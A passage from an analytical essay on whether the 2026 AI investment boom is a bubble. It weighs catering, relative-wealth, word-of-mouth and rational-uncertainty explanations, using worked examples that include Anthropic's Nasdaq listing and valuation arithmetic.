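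The effect was small, however. Disagreement explained about 1.4 percent of the variation in companies' investment, while the sales measure explained 48 percent. The calculation leaves out anything that affected all companies at once, so it could miss much of the effect of a national boom. The allowance for real opportunities is also incomplete, because a new technology can make analysts disagree and also create opportunities that do not show up in sales for years, as is happening with AI.

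Polk and Sapienza used company accounts to look for overpriced shares. Reported profits often exceed the cash a company has received, for example because it counts a sale before the customer pays. Polk and Sapienza subtracted each company's normal gap from its actual gap and treated any remainder as a sign of overpricing, because earlier studies had found that shares in companies with a large remainder tended to perform poorly afterwards. Their sample covered American companies from 1963 to 2000.

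A one-standard-deviation increase in the remainder was associated with extra investment equal to about 7 percent of the average company's investment. The figure was 5 percent among companies that sold no new shares, so selling shares can't be the whole explanation. The relationship was about twice as strong in companies that spent heavily on research, whose projects are hard to value, and about 50 percent stronger where shares changed hands often. Catering would produce both patterns. The relationship was also unusually strong in 1998–2000.

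To deal with the objection about good opportunities, Polk and Sapienza adjusted for analysts' profit forecasts and for Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. Gilchrist and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the study for using Tobin's Q, because an overpriced share raises it too. The adjustment could therefore remove part of the effect being measured, which would make the estimate too low but would not undermine the finding that an effect exists.

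Polk and Sapienza also found that companies that invested unusually heavily had lower share returns afterwards, mainly among research-heavy companies and those with frequently traded shares. Good opportunities alone would not explain this. Polk and Sapienza acknowledge that the joint-test problem still applies, and investors might have accepted lower returns because they thought these companies were less risky. Another possibility is that managers who are sincerely too optimistic about their customers report generous profits and build too much without any thought of the share price.

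Gilchrist and colleagues cite some earlier studies that concluded that investment mostly follows fundamentals. Overall, the evidence suggests that overpricing raises investment somewhat, and more so in companies that are hard to value.

### Why people might overinvest knowingly

The explanations so far require somebody to be wrong about what an asset is worth. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) presents a model in which rational people who dislike risk overinvest in a new technology, possibly even when they should expect to lose money. They overinvest because their standard of living depends on how rich they are compared with the people around them. Houses and childcare, for example, cost more in a town where everyone else has become wealthy. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo said in an article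 for Stanford's business school (Rigoglioso, 2007).

Imagine a town where each household has $100,000 and can invest in a technology that has a one-in-eight chance of paying back seven times the stake, and otherwise pays nothing. A $20,000 investment returns $17,500 on average, so it is a bad bet. But suppose all of a household's neighbours invest $20,000 each. If the technology succeeds, each neighbour has $220,000 and they bid up house prices, so a household that stayed out can no longer afford to live there. If it fails, the neighbours have $80,000 each, and the household that stayed out is only a little better off. Investing can therefore serve as insurance against the neighbours getting rich, and people routinely buy insurance that loses them money on average.

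Each household that invests makes it riskier for the others to stay out. A riskier technology can also widen the gap between those who invest and those who do not, so overinvestment in the model increases with risk. This might help explain why booms form around new technologies with uncertain but potentially enormous profits. Rigoglioso gives the example of American telecommunications companies, which laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed. By 2003 the value of fibre-optic networks had fallen more than 90 percent from its peak.

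The fibre-optic case fits the model, but it would also fit catering or simple misjudgement. A companion paper, *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, applies the same idea to share prices. Haruvy tested it in a laboratory and, in *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, reports larger bubbles when participants learned the highest payoff in their market than when they learned about people doing worse. This supports a link between envy and bubbles. It is weaker support for the model, because Haruvy suggests that seeing the highest payoff may have made participants feel they were losing and so more willing to gamble, whereas the households in the model always dislike risk.

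### AI companies that pay from cash flow

A company that pays for data centres out of its own profits does not need to sell shares, so overpricing cannot lower its costs in the way Gilchrist and colleagues describe. Until recently the largest cloud companies largely funded themselves this way, but their spending has begun to exceed the cash they bring in. In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than its operations brought in, its first such quarter in more than 20 years as a public company (Lake, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, 2026). Meta had a shortfall of $2.12 billion in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026) and plans to raise cash by issuing a new class of non-voting shares (The Straits Times, *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*, 2026).

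Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares in June, a sale that Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, describes as the largest share offering in history. But that is a small part of a company worth trillions. In the model, if a company sells 2 percent of itself at a price 40 percent too high, the return it needs from new equipment falls only from 20 to about 19 percent. Frontier labs depend more on investors. Anthropic's listing and a private placement raised $119.5 billion, about 7 percent of its market value on 19 November. If its shares were 40 percent overpriced, the required return would fall to about 17 percent.

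Catering could affect a company with any amount of cash, but only if shareholders want the spending. In July Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, and its shares fell more than 6 percent the next day. Managers who cared only about the share price would have had a reason to cut the plan. This counts against a simple version of the theory, though one day's trading can't rule out catering at other times or in other companies.

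Fear of falling behind can lead companies to build even without outside money, and executives describe something like it. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* (2026). He argued that surplus infrastructure would still be useful to the company. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, told a conference in October 2026 that "by the time you need it, it's too late". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees risks in both "underreacting" and "overextension", and says that competition adds to the pressure. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that the company could use all its planned compute profitably, but he worried about the rest of the world's plans.

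These executives need not be irrational or overconfident. Suppose too little capacity would cost a company $30 billion in lost business, while too much would waste $10 billion. The company should build if it sees more than a one-in-four chance of needing the capacity, even though the data centres may well sit empty. But some of that $30 billion in business would go to a rival, so the industry would not lose it. If two cloud companies each spend $10 billion only to stop the other from taking their customers, both decisions may be sensible, but together the companies have spent $20 billion without adding any revenue.

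## The case that the AI boom is a word-of-mouth bubble

Companies can overbuild without any contagion among investors, so someone who calls the AI boom a bubble may not think that word of mouth caused it. Gary Gensler, Ken Griffin and Ed Zitron, three of the best-known people to call it a bubble, worry mainly about how much companies are spending and whether customers will ever pay enough to cover it. The word-of-mouth view also requires that many investors bought because others had already made money.

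### What the sceptics mean by a bubble

Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, from 2021 to 2025, told CNN in November 2026 that "it's already a bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). He argues that investors paid for railways, for electricity in the 1920s and for the internet in the 1990s, and that each boom ended in a serious setback (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession*). He said markets "fund the infrastructure in anticipation of revenues, but the revenues come later" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*). He said of Anthropic that "they don't have the cash flows yet" (Power and Consequences, 2026, *Newsmax National Report and Bloomberg The Close*).

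Gensler says large technology companies are spending five times as much in 2026 as three years earlier, which he considers too much, too fast, according to Коммерсантъ's *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026). He expects a recession to begin before the presidential election of November 2028, similar to the one after the internet boom but milder than the one in 2008. Large technology companies would probably survive it, but heavily indebted chip-rental firms could go bankrupt, according to 凤凰网's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026).

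None of this requires contagion, because the same recession could follow if every lender and investor had separately made the same over-optimistic forecast. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because Gensler picks three booms that ended badly, and they give little guidance about when the AI boom might end.

Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, said in October 2026 that investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. As evidence, he said that American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI models, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026), and that they were looking harder at what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble*. But he does not think a bubble makes a technology unimportant, or that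 investors should avoid it. "Any radical transformation of our economy is generally intertwined with a bubble," he said, adding that he wished he had kept his Amazon shares through the internet crash. His position is closer to the costly build-out view than to the word-of-mouth view.

Zitron, a technology writer, is harsher. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), he adds up about $4.6 trillion of promised payments. More than $3 trillion of this is in leases, purchase contracts and guarantees that large technology companies do not record as debts. Anthropic has promised another $895 billion to its suppliers, and OpenAI has promised $718 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

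Zitron's total overstates how much money is at risk. If OpenAI promises Oracle $100 for compute, and Oracle promises $60 of that to the owner of a data centre, his method gives $160 of obligations, although OpenAI's payment would cover Oracle's rent. His worry about the chain of obligations is sounder, because Oracle would still owe the $60 if OpenAI failed to pay.

Zitron also complains that newspapers reported the $3 trillion figure for months without causing much alarm. This complaint is closer to Shiller's account, in which a boom makes people pay less attention to reasons for caution. But investors may have read about the commitments and decided that the companies could afford them.

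### Official warnings and automatic buying

The Bank of England has warned about AI share prices for more than a year. In October 2025 its financial policy committee said that "equity valuations appear stretched", according to Fortune (2025). In the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee wrote that good profits had helped to raise AI share prices, but that valuations had become more stretched on some measures. The profit forecasts behind those prices assumed that companies would finish their data centres, keep finding finance and win customers quickly enough.

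Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned on 9 November that investors might be counting on gains that would arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. The Bank still considered AI shares highly valued after the autumn's price falls, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026).

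High valuations worry the Bank of England mostly because a sudden fall could spread to other markets; a gradual fall worries it less. On 10 November, deputy governor Sarah Breeden called the recent selling orderly and said that lower prices for AI companies' shares and debt were not necessarily a problem, according to 新浪网's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", as Wilkins reports. The economy could depend on AI in this way even if AI shares were correctly priced.

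The Bank's July report does mention feedback. It says that money from small investors, some of it through exchange-traded funds (which trade like shares), "may have added momentum" to rising share prices. It also notes that hedge funds are borrowing more and that leveraged exchange-traded funds, which borrow to multiply gains and losses, have grown rapidly.

A leveraged fund can add to a price rise even if nobody is talking about the shares. Suppose a fund promises investors twice the daily return on AI shares. It takes $100 from them, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares rise 10 percent, the fund holds $220 and still owes $100, so its investors now have $120. To double the next day's return, it has to hold $240 of shares, so it buys another $20. If the shares had fallen 10 percent, the fund would hold $180 and its investors would have $80, so it would have to sell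 $20 of shares to get down to $160.

Hedge funds that limit their borrowing to a multiple of their own money face a similar calculation. In the week of Anthropic's listing, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, although prices later partly recovered. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified recent price moves by cutting their borrowing, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A researcher who looked only at prices could mistake such selling for panic spreading from person to person.

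### Small investors and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 was the kind of event that gets people talking. The Harvard professor David Yoffie said beforehand, "No company in history has grown so big, so fast" (Landymore). Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Small investors could therefore have bought up to about $16 billion of shares at the offer price.

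The shares ended their first day above the offer price. Landymore reports a 12 percent fall, apparently the next day, which would have taken the price to about $85.50. The company values below assume about 18 billion shares, the number implied by the values ABC News reported.

| Time | Share price | Change from offer price | Company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | – | $1.50 trillion |
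| Opening, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% | $2.01 trillion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% | $1.75 trillion |
| After the 12 percent fall | about $85.50 | +3% | $1.54 trillion |
| Morning, 2 December | $112.71 | +36% | $2.03 trillion |

Investors' returns depended on when they bought. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares at the offer price had about $1,340 when trading opened. Someone who spent $1,000 at the opening price had about $870 by the end of the day and about $770 after the next drop in price. If winners talk more than losers, as Kaustia and Knüpfer's findings suggest, friends would have heard more about the first investor's gain than the second's loss.

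The share price did not follow the pattern of a simple feedback loop. The opening gain should have drawn in more buyers, but the price fell within hours. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main American share indexes reached seven-month lows that day because of worries about AI. After the 12 percent fall, investors who extrapolate from recent prices should have expected further losses, but the price rose about 32 percent in less than two weeks.

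Enthusiasm may have returned, or investors may have decided that they had sold too cheaply. On 23 November, Morningstar valued the share at $92, a little above the estimated low and well below the price on 2 December. Two weeks of prices can't show whether contagion played a part or how much of the buying came from small investors.

The listing does show how a few buyers can change the value of a very large company. The offering covered only about 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. When the price rose from $83 to $111.50, those shares gained about $28 billion, but the company's market value increased by more than $500 billion.

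Feedback could be strong in such a market, because a small number of new buyers can move the price a lot when few shares are for sale. Stan reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and would benefit if investors believed this. If Anthropic's employees and early investors sell more of their shares, each new buyer will have less effect on the price.

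News outlets also disagreed about Anthropic's total value at the end of its first day. ABC News put it at $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion. Both reported the same share price, so they must have used different numbers of shares, about 18 billion for ABC News and about 13.4 billion for Bhuiyan.

The figures most likely differ because only the higher one includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those it owes to employees. Both counts are useful, but comparing the higher figure from one day with the lower figure from another would show a $450 billion fall that never happened.

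### How researchers could test for contagion

The Bank of England had good reason to be cautious in writing "may have added momentum". Money often flows into AI funds after prices rise, but good profits can cause both the rise and the buying.

Researchers could test for contagion by copying Bailey and colleagues' study of house buyers. Anthropic's listing reportedly made thousands of people millionaires. Researchers could compare these people's friends in distant cities with the friends of similar engineers whose employers had not listed. Both groups would see the same share prices and read the same news, but only the first would know somebody who had just become rich. If it then bought more AI shares than the second, word of mouth would be the most likely reason.

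The researchers would also need to check whether friends of Anthropic's employees had learned something useful about the company, because Pool and colleagues' work on fund managers shows that investors can pass each other valuable information by talking. They could check whether the friends also bought shares in AI companies that Anthropic's employees had no special knowledge of. Such purchases would look more like contagious enthusiasm.

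### Private investors and funding rounds

Professional investors in private companies can also see one another's gains. In a funding round, a private company sells new shares at a negotiated price, and earlier investors use that price to revalue their existing shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. The offer price in November 2026 implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $500 billion that October, and the company is now seeking $1.25 trillion.

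Word of mouth might work especially well for investments in private AI companies. Investors who think the price is too high can stay out, but they usually can't sell the shares short, so the optimists set the price. A venture fund can then show its backers a large paper gain and ask them for more money, some of which may go into the next round. Other funds may worry about explaining to their backers why they missed the gain.

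Revenue growth is an alternative explanation for much of the increase. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan. The February valuation was therefore about 83 times the previous year's revenue, while the November offer price was about 46 times the annualized revenue of early 2026, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales.

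The valuation should have risen faster than revenue if enthusiasm alone had driven it. Investors could still be wrong to extrapolate the revenue growth, but they would be responding to news about the business as well as to one another's profits. Private valuations can also stall without a public market to push them down, as OpenAI's reduced target suggests.

### Copying between company boards

A company can copy a popular story, just as it can copy a rival's spending. Before listing its shares in June 2026, SpaceX presented itself as both a rocket company and an AI company. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised $1 trillion in annual revenue before the end of the decade. SpaceX also predicted that its AI sales might eventually reach $26.5 trillion, which Landymore notes is more than China's economic output.

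SpaceX raised about $75 billion in the offering and was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but by 19 November its value had fallen to about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News. Its new label looks like catering to investors, but it was not just marketing, because SpaceX also had its own AI business.

Evidence of copying among the large cloud companies is harder to find. Their spending has risen together, but this could also have happened because better models brought each of them more customers. To show copying, a researcher would need to find a company that raised its spending after a rival did, by more than its own orders justified. Executives' remarks about the danger of underinvesting suggest that they watch their rivals closely, but they don't show what any company would have spent if it had ignored its rivals.

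Companies that buy AI services may copy each other too. If they signed up because competitors had, that would help explain why Griffin sees such uneven results. In what may be a correction, Landymore reports that many customers have set tighter spending limits or moved part of their work to cheaper Chinese models. Customers who were only following fashion would not have reacted to the cost.

### Stories that pushed prices down

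In late February 2026, a small firm called Citrini Research published a report that imagined an economic crisis in 2028. In its scenario, AI advanced so fast that many well-paid office workers lost their jobs and stopped paying their mortgages, and share prices collapsed.

The report reached millions of readers on social media and contributed to a one-day fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Shares fell in businesses that AI might replace or weaken, such as IBM and the software company Datadog, while investors bought shares in the grocery chain Kroger and the bleach maker Clorox.

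The Citrini report is good evidence that a story can spread between investors and move prices within days. It described a hypothetical future and revealed no new company accounts, though its argument may have alerted some readers to a real risk they had not considered. Investors also had news about tariffs to consider that day, so the report did not cause all of the fall. Economists and professional investors soon criticised the scenario, and Griffin's trading firm, Citadel Securities, published a rebuttal.

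Unlike Shiller's loop, this episode began with a story rather than a price change, and the story assumed that AI would work extremely well. The episode therefore shows that investors catch ideas from each other, but not that past gains bring in new buyers. It also helps explain how a crash might spread even though people who have lost money may keep quiet about it, because anyone can share a frightening report without admitting to a loss.

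Altman caused a smaller episode in August 2025, when technology shares fell after he used the word "bubble" in answer to a reporter's question, Fortune reports. This is weaker evidence of contagion because Altman runs a frontier lab, so investors had good reason to think he knew something about demand for AI that they did not.

Constant talk about a bubble might also keep one from growing. Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, calls the current market a "self-correcting bubble", according to 凤凰网. He argues that worries about high valuations help prevent an unsustainable surge. In the epidemic model, this would mean enthusiasts win over fewer people and lose interest sooner.

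Yardeni adds that shares in chip makers now cost less, relative to profits, than the average American share. This is evidence against runaway enthusiasm for those companies, but it could also mean that investors expect chip makers' profits to fall, in which case the shares may not be cheap.

### Whether companies with their own data can catch the enthusiasm

The main objection to the word-of-mouth view is that small investors supply little of the money. Even if they took their full share of Anthropic's offering, the $16 billion they paid would equal about 2 percent of the $765 billion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. A few large companies make most of the decisions about that spending. They have less need to rely on gossip because they can see how much compute their customers use, how quickly usage is growing and how many orders they have to turn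 away.

Defenders of the word-of-mouth view reply that experts follow each other too. Hong and colleagues found this among professional fund managers, who can read company accounts as well as anyone. Copying can even be rational. Suppose strong and weak demand for AI are equally likely, and several cloud companies decide in turn whether to build, each with a private forecast that is right 70 percent of the time.

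The first two companies have favourable forecasts and build. The third has an unfavourable forecast, but it can infer that both rivals had favourable ones. Two favourable forecasts outweigh one unfavourable forecast of the same quality, so it should put the chance of strong demand at 70 percent. It builds, and so does every company after it. Economists call this an informational cascade. The whole industry appears to agree, but the agreement comes from only two forecasts. If demand is going to be weak, there is a 9 percent chance that both were wrong.

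Good usage data can stop a cascade. If the third company's own forecast is right 95 percent of the time, an unfavourable forecast should lower its estimated probability of strong demand to about 22 percent, even after two rivals have built. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the quality of the data. Usage figures are very good evidence of demand this month, but a company ordering a data centre today needs to predict demand several years from now, and it may have no better information about that than its rivals do.

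Current usage may also depend on the boom. Microsoft earned about $34 billion from AI in the year to June 2026, and about $24 billion of that came from OpenAI, according to figures cited by Zitron. OpenAI pays for some of its compute with money from investors. If those investors were acting on enthusiasm spread by word of mouth, some of their money would reach Microsoft as rising demand for its data centres. Microsoft's executives could then respond sensibly to their own data and still build too much.

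## The case that high AI prices are a reasonable bet

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a peak of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, then fell back to 1,114 by October 2002. Many people call this a bubble. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have argued that prices could have followed much the same path even if every investor had been level-headed and ignored what friends were buying. They give two separate arguments, and defenders of today's AI prices use both.

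### How uncertainty raises a price

If a company's dividend grows at a steady rate, the price of its share is:

P = D/(r − g)

D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors require, and g, in this section, is the growth rate of the dividend, not the feedback strength. If D is $5, r is 10 percent and investors are sure that g is 5 percent, the share is worth $100, or 20 times the dividend.

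Now suppose they think growth is equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent. Expected growth is still 5 percent, but the share would be worth $62.50 with slow growth and $250 with fast growth, for an average of $156.25, or 31.25 times the dividend. Uncertainty alone has raised the price by 56 percent, because fast growth adds $150 to the value and slow growth subtracts only $37.50.

When investors find out which growth rate is right, someone who paid $156.25 either gains or loses 60 percent. The loss would look like a burst bubble, although the price was fair given what anyone knew at the time.

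The price can also swing a lot before then. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share with equal chances of 1 and 9 percent growth, which is worth 55.56 times its dividend. If the chance of slow growth rises from 50 to 60 percent, the share loses 16 percent of its value. Uncertain growth also makes the price more sensitive to interest rates. If investors start to require a 12 percent return instead of 10, a share with certain growth of 5 percent loses 29 percent of its value, while one with equal chances of 2 and 8 percent loses 44 percent.

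The formula exaggerates the effect of uncertainty because it assumes that growth rates differ forever. If growth is 2 or 8 percent for only 20 years and 5 percent after that, uncertainty raises the price by 8 percent, from 20 to about 21.7 times the dividend. But a young AI company has a much wider range of possible growth rates. If its dividend might grow by either 5 or 25 percent a year for 20 years, the share is worth about 179 times the dividend, compared with 77 times for certain growth of 15 percent. The argument is therefore much stronger for frontier labs than for a company like Microsoft, which earns most of its money from established businesses.

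### Testing the argument on the internet boom

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), Pástor and Veronesi tested whether uncertainty could explain prices at the peak. They compared each company's market value with its book value, which is what the shareholders own according to the accounts, because many technology companies paid no dividends. Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value on 10 March 2000.

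In one version of the calculation, investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges. Competition would end these extra profits after 20 years on average. If investors had been certain about the 3 points, the companies would have been worth 4.87 times book value. For them to be worth 8.55 times book value, investors' uncertainty about the 3 points needed a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

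Since Pástor and Veronesi chose uncertainty of 3.38 points to match the price, the match proves nothing by itself. They therefore checked the model against volatility, the size of the swings in share returns. With that much uncertainty, the model implies volatility of about 47 percent a year. Actual volatility was 41 percent in March 2000 and averaged 47 percent over 2000. Without uncertainty, the model gives only about 25 percent.

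The model can also explain the crash. Nasdaq companies earned 9 percent on their book value in 1999 and lost 3 percent in 2000. In the model, investors respond by cutting the extra profit they expect, from 3 percentage points to 0.9, and the ratio of market value to book value falls from 6.9 to 3.4 during 2000, close to the actual fall to 3.5.

These matches are impressive, but feedback between investors also makes prices volatile, and a disappointing year could end a boom driven by that feedback as easily as a reasonable one. Pástor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally and do not try to rule out other explanations. Their results also depend on how soon competition arrives. If it took 15 years on average, investors would have needed to expect about 5 points of extra profit. The calculation shows that sensible people could have paid the prices of March 2000, but not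 that the actual buyers were sensible.

### Why prices might fall when a technology succeeds

The other argument is that investors require a higher return as AI spreads through the economy, because owning many different shares no longer gives them much protection. While AI is a small part of the economy, an investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little if it fails. Once most companies depend on AI, a failure would hurt nearly all of those shares at once, and perhaps the investor's job too.

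The $100 share in the earlier example has expected growth of 5 percent and a required return of 10 percent. If good early results raise expected growth to 6 percent and the required return to 10.5 percent, the price rises to $111. As AI then spreads through the economy, expected growth rises to 6.5 percent, but investors now require 12.5 percent, and the price drops to $83. The share has lost a quarter of its peak value even though the company's prospects improved at each step.

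*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models this process. Businesses first try a new technology on a small scale, and the whole economy adopts it only if it seems productive enough. The model fits some facts about the internet and railway booms. Nasdaq shares became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market between 1997 and 2002, and railway shares also became much more sensitive in the 1850s. Railway shares fell further than other shares in 1857, around the time American railways began to expand west of the Mississippi.

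In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (March 2026), Gutierrez and Ready challenged the model using its original code. They found that the boom and crash in prices depended on the unrealistic assumption that the economy decides on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from never adopting it to adopting it now. The risk to the whole economy then jumps, and prices fall.

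If businesses can adopt the technology whenever it pays, good news brings adoption forward gradually. The return investors require rises slowly, higher expected profits outweigh that increase, and prices keep rising. The 2009 paper missed this because, for the realistic version, it reported only the ratio of market value to book value. That ratio falls, but only because book value grows faster than the share price. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash in the realistic version only with assumptions they consider implausible.

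They also looked for prices falling while profits were still improving, the pattern that would distinguish this argument from others. Internet shares did not show it, because their profits fell along with their prices. AI shares had not shown it by December 2025, when prices and profits were both still rising.

An index of chip makers' shares had fallen about 24 percent from its June high by 19 October 2026, according to *AI Bubble*, an article from CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai. If forecasts of chip makers' profits kept improving over those months, the fall would be some evidence for the argument about risk. But in the model, shares outside the technology industry fall too, and the S&P 500 was still up for the year.

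In *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) apply both arguments to AI and conclude that share prices will probably fall at some point even if they are rational today. That conclusion goes further than the 2009 model allows. Investors in the model never expect a fall, because if they did, they would sell and the price would drop immediately. Prices tend to fall only in the cases that people later recognise as technological revolutions, and investors cannot tell in advance which cases those will be. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is visible only in hindsight, and that strong profit growth could outweigh the extra risk.

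The argument about uncertain growth is the better defence of today's prices, because it does not depend on when businesses adopt AI and so this criticism does not apply to it.

### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. To see how much profit would justify that, suppose investors require 10 percent a year, receive no dividends for ten years and can then sell their shares at 20 times the company's yearly profit:

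Value needed in ten years = $1.75 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $4.54 trillion

Yearly profit needed = $4.54 trillion/20 = $227 billion

Revenue needed = $227 billion/0.30 = $757 billion

The last step assumes that Anthropic keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. If its annualized revenue is now about $68 billion, it has to grow by 27 percent a year for ten years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

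| Assumption changed | Yearly profit needed | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $227 billion | $757 billion | 27% |
| Investors require 15 percent | $354 billion | $1.18 trillion | 33% |
| Profit is 15 percent of revenue | $227 billion | $1.51 trillion | 36% |
| Shares sell at 10 times profit | $454 billion | $1.51 trillion | 36% |
| Company is worth $1.3 trillion today | $169 billion | $562 billion | 24% |

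The last row uses the lower value that Bhuiyan reported.

None of these figures account for new shares that Anthropic may issue over the decade, for example to pay employees or buy compute. If the number of shares grew by 3 percent a year, today's shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, and Anthropic would need yearly profit of about $305 billion and revenue of about $1.02 trillion for them to earn their 10 percent.

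Growth of 27 percent a year would be slow by Anthropic's recent standards. If its revenue doubled in each of the next two years, growth of 14 percent a year would be enough for the remaining eight. The required revenue is harder to imagine. It is more than twice Nvidia's, which comes to about $326 billion a year at the quarterly rate that Wang and Chen cite.

### A small chance of an enormous payoff

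Anthropic does not have to be likely to earn $227 billion a year. That figure is an average over good and bad outcomes, so a small chance of a much larger profit would do just as well. Suppose that Anthropic either succeeds or becomes worthless:

| Chance of success | Value needed in ten years if it succeeds | Yearly profit needed if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $9.1 trillion | $454 billion |
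| 1 in 10 | $45 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| 1 in 20 | $91 trillion | $4.5 trillion |

A profit of $2.3 trillion is roughly 2 percent of what the world now produces in a year. No company has come close to earning that much, but people who defend high AI prices think AI may come to do a large share of the world's paid work. Beltratti and Bezzecchi (2026), in *AI, the market, and the value of possible worlds*, compare AI shares to an option, which gives its owner a share of the gains if things go well and limits the loss if they don't. They say investors are also paying for the chance that AI will speed up technological progress.

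The main evidence for such a large payoff is how fast AI has been improving. AI models became much more capable during 2026, and customers paid for the improvement. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was more than three times that of all of 2025. AI is also spreading quickly. About 70 percent of firms are actively adopting it, according to a 2026 survey that Gutierrez and Ready cite. An investor who in 2024 gave AI a 5 percent chance of transforming the economy could reasonably give it a higher chance now.

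Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has bet more than $64 billion on this view through commitments to OpenAI. He told shareholders in June 2026 that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy", according to Tangermann (2026) in Futurism. He thinks the AI revolution is probably 50 times bigger than the internet boom. He did not rule out a crash, but said that electronics and car companies had crashed in 1929 and then grown for the next hundred years. The journalist Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, also doubts that money will be what stops AI.

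The argument's weakness is that it can justify almost any price. If Anthropic's valuation were ten times as high, defenders of the price could imagine a payoff ten times as large. They need an independent way to estimate the odds, and past records suggest that enormous, lasting profits are rare. Pástor and Veronesi examined 2,969 companies with at least 15 years of continuous accounts. Only 35 of them, or 1.2 percent, averaged a yearly profit above 33 percent of book value, and the sample leaves out companies that failed early.

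They also calculated that Yahoo's price in March 2000 was justified if investors believed it had at least a 1-in-152 chance of matching Microsoft's profit record over the previous 12 years. That belief seems reasonable, and Yahoo's later decline does not prove it wrong, since an outcome with those odds usually doesn't happen.

The odds implied by different companies' prices have to be consistent with each other. Suppose that only one frontier lab can win, and that the winner will be worth $9.1 trillion in ten years. Anthropic's price then implies a 50 percent chance of winning, and OpenAI's target of $1.25 trillion implies 36 percent. That leaves 14 percent for Google DeepMind and everyone else, which looks too low. If the winner will be worth $45 trillion, the two companies' chances fall to 10 and 7 percent, leaving 83 percent for rivals. Today's prices therefore make more sense as a bet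 that the winner will be worth far more than $9.1 trillion, or that several labs can share the market.

### Why AI could succeed and its makers earn little

A technology can be very valuable to society without making much money for the companies that produce it. Suppose an AI model does a piece of legal work that would otherwise cost a law firm $1,000. If the lab spends $10 running the model and charges the firm $100, the firm saves $900 and the lab makes $90.

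Then a competitor releases an open model, which anybody can download and run, and it does the work equally well. Cloud companies offer it for $15, so the lab has to match that price. The law firm now gains $985 and the lab makes $5. Together they still gain $990, but the lab's profit on the job has fallen by 94 percent. Lower prices would attract more customers, but the lab would need 18 times as much work to earn what it did before.

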